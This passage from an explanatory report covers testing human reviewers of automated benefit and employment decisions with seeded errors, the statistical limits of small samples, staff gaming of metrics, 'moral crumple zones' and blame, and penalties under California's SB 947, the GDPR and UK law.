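2. She adds an old tax record with a wage from a job that has ended, so the software recommends a refusal. A letter of dismissal stays among the attachments.
3. The software assigns the file to a reviewer like any other.
4. The reviewer decides it, and the software blocks the letter and the payment.
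5. The office records the result and tells the reviewer that the case was a test.

The planted errors have to be hard enough to make the test informative. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models handled them too easily, and better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Similarly, the office could remove the employer's latest report from a file and see whether the reviewer asks for it.

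Planted errors also don't measure how often a reviewer objects to a correct recommendation. A reviewer who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score. The office therefore needs to plant correct recommendations in the files too.

The ICO suggests a variant it calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information when she disagrees with the AI. In the benefits office, a reviewer who had entered "grant" on a test file might see a false recommendation to refuse. This tests whether she keeps to a sound judgement when the system contradicts it, which an ordinary seeded case doesn't test separately.

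#### How much 30 cases can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 30 seeded errors, or 50%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 18 points either way. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 67%, so in the long run she might catch anywhere from a third to two thirds of such errors.

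A colleague who catches 20 of 30 errors has an interval of 49% to 81%. If the two reviewers were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Among ten reviewers who each had the same 50% chance of catching any error, the best would typically catch about 19 of 30 and the worst about 11, so a manager who ranked them would mostly be rewarding luck.

Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 cases per reviewer, or almost five months at one a day. The team's overall catch rate is easier to measure. If the ten reviewers together catch 150 of 300 different seeded errors, the interval is 44% to 56%, so managers can conclude that about half of such errors get through. At one test file per reviewer per day, this takes 30 working days and uses two and a half hours of the team's time daily, enough to review ten real applications.

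The result applies only to the kinds of error the office planted. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert by giving them more to find. If so, applicants benefit, but the measured rate won't hold if the office stops planting errors.

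#### Performing for the measure

Once reviewers know what their managers count, they can improve the figure without improving their decisions.

| Measure | What a reviewer or manager might do | A check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overturn a few borderline refusals every week | Reinvestigate some of the overturned refusals |
| Time per case | Leave one file open while working on another | Look for files with overlapping times |
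| Agreement with colleagues | Refuse whenever in doubt, because most colleagues would | Have a third person establish the facts |
| Appeals lost | Talk applicants out of appealing | Phone a random sample of people the office refused |
| Seeded errors caught | Tell colleagues what the test files look like | Compare the result with errors found in real files |

These habits become more tempting if pay or promotion depends on the figures. The office would do better to use the results to correct its data, training and staffing. It should question an employee's performance only when several measures indicate the same problem, and only after somebody has read that person's files.

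### The moral crumple zone

When a refusal is found to be wrong, the reviewer's signature is in the file, but there is no record of her managers, the vendor or the officials who cut the budget. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

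One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Press coverage focused on human error. But the plant's managers had known about a clogging problem for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

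In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

Elish accepts that these operators' actions contributed to both accidents, but objects to accounts that stop there. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents, so it shows how operators can be blamed but not how often they are. Operators aren't always blamed. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press reported a computer error. By then, months of inquiries had assigned the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen the malfunction.

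A benefits reviewer is easier to blame than those technicians, because the letter of dismissal was in the file and anyone can say afterwards that she should have read it. That is true but unfair if she had only five minutes for the case. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Taking her name off the decision would not solve this, because nobody would then have to explain or reconsider the refusal. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's.

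Her concern is compatible with naming a decision-maker if the office separates answering for a decision from taking the blame for it. A reviewer should be able to explain any decision she signed and help to correct it. Blame should depend on whether she had the authority, competence, information and time to decide differently. If she lacked one of these, the person who withheld it is more to blame.

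Naming more overseers can make responsibility less clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found a risk that neither of the two formal overseers would take responsibility. Each could assume that the other was checking.

### What each person can fairly answer for

The same wrong refusal of the woman's claim can be the fault of different people.

| What happened | Who should mainly answer for it |
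|---|---|
| The reviewer had 15 minutes and didn't open the letter | The reviewer |
| Managers left half the posts empty, so she had five minutes | The managers |
| The vendor's software lost the letter while importing the file, and the vendor knew about the fault | The vendor |
| The vendor sold the score for sorting files, but managers told staff to follow it | The managers |
| Seeded cases had shown that reviewers missed half of such errors, and nothing changed | The managers |

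The vendor may share responsibility in the fourth case. If it knows that customers are using its tool to make decisions it wasn't designed to make, it can't fairly rely on a disclaimer in the manual. In its work on recruitment, the ICO noted that many suppliers had not designed or marketed their scoring tools to make decisions, but employers were using them that way. The ICO now expects developers to review the tools' design and marketing, and perhaps to give customers new advice.

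The last case gives managers a reason to avoid testing their reviewers, since they become responsible for fixing any problem they find and can otherwise say they didn't know about it. A policy should therefore make the tests compulsory and require that the results go to the board. The same records protect a reviewer, because they show how many files she had that day and which version of the software she was using.

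### Penalties and the right to sue

Under California's SB 947, the Labor Commissioner can investigate an employer, issue a citation, order temporary relief and bring a civil action, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Workers can't sue for a violation on their own behalf (they have no "private right of action"), as the bill's sponsor confirms in the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* shows that the original proposal included that right. Legislators later removed it.

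A commentary in National Law Review (2026) argues that workers could still sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf. SB 947 doesn't mention that act, so a court may have to decide whether they can. Even if they can, the commentary says, they could not recover lost wages or damages for distress. Workers may be able to get their jobs back through the Labor Commissioner, since CDF Labor Law (2026), writing before the governor signed the bill, listed reinstatement among the commissioner's remedies.

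The $500 penalty is small enough for enforcement rates to matter. If a proper review before a dismissal took $120 of a manager's time, and $500 were the only cost of breaking the law, skipping the review would be cheaper unless the authorities penalised at least 24% of violations. Punitive damages and legal fees could lower that threshold. But many violations may go undetected, because an employer that hides its reliance on the output is unlikely to send the notice that would alert the worker.

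A proposed federal law, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. National Law Review describes the bill as unlikely to advance.

The maximum penalties in Europe are far higher. Article 83 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority fine an organisation that breaches Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can also order the organisation to change or stop the processing. Each member state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies, so a benefits office might face only an order. People can complain to the authority and challenge its response in court, as OQ did in the SCHUFA case. They can also claim compensation from the organisation.

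The UK has a similar system, with a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. British law generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, so an employer whose managers rubber-stamp rejections breaks the rules mainly by failing to provide those safeguards. So far the ICO has used fairly gentle methods in recruitment. It published its findings on more than 30 employers on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the ICO also wrote to 16 organisations it believed were automating recruitment decisions, and that they committed to improving. Those commitments may help future applicants but not the people the software has already rejected.

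Neither SB 947 nor the European rules on automated decisions require reviewers to catch a set share of errors. An employer whose reviewer corroborates a wrong output in good faith can still comply with SB 947. In its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to set target accuracy rates when they test an AI system and to report the results to senior management. It lists mystery shopping, which tests the reviewers themselves, only as an option.
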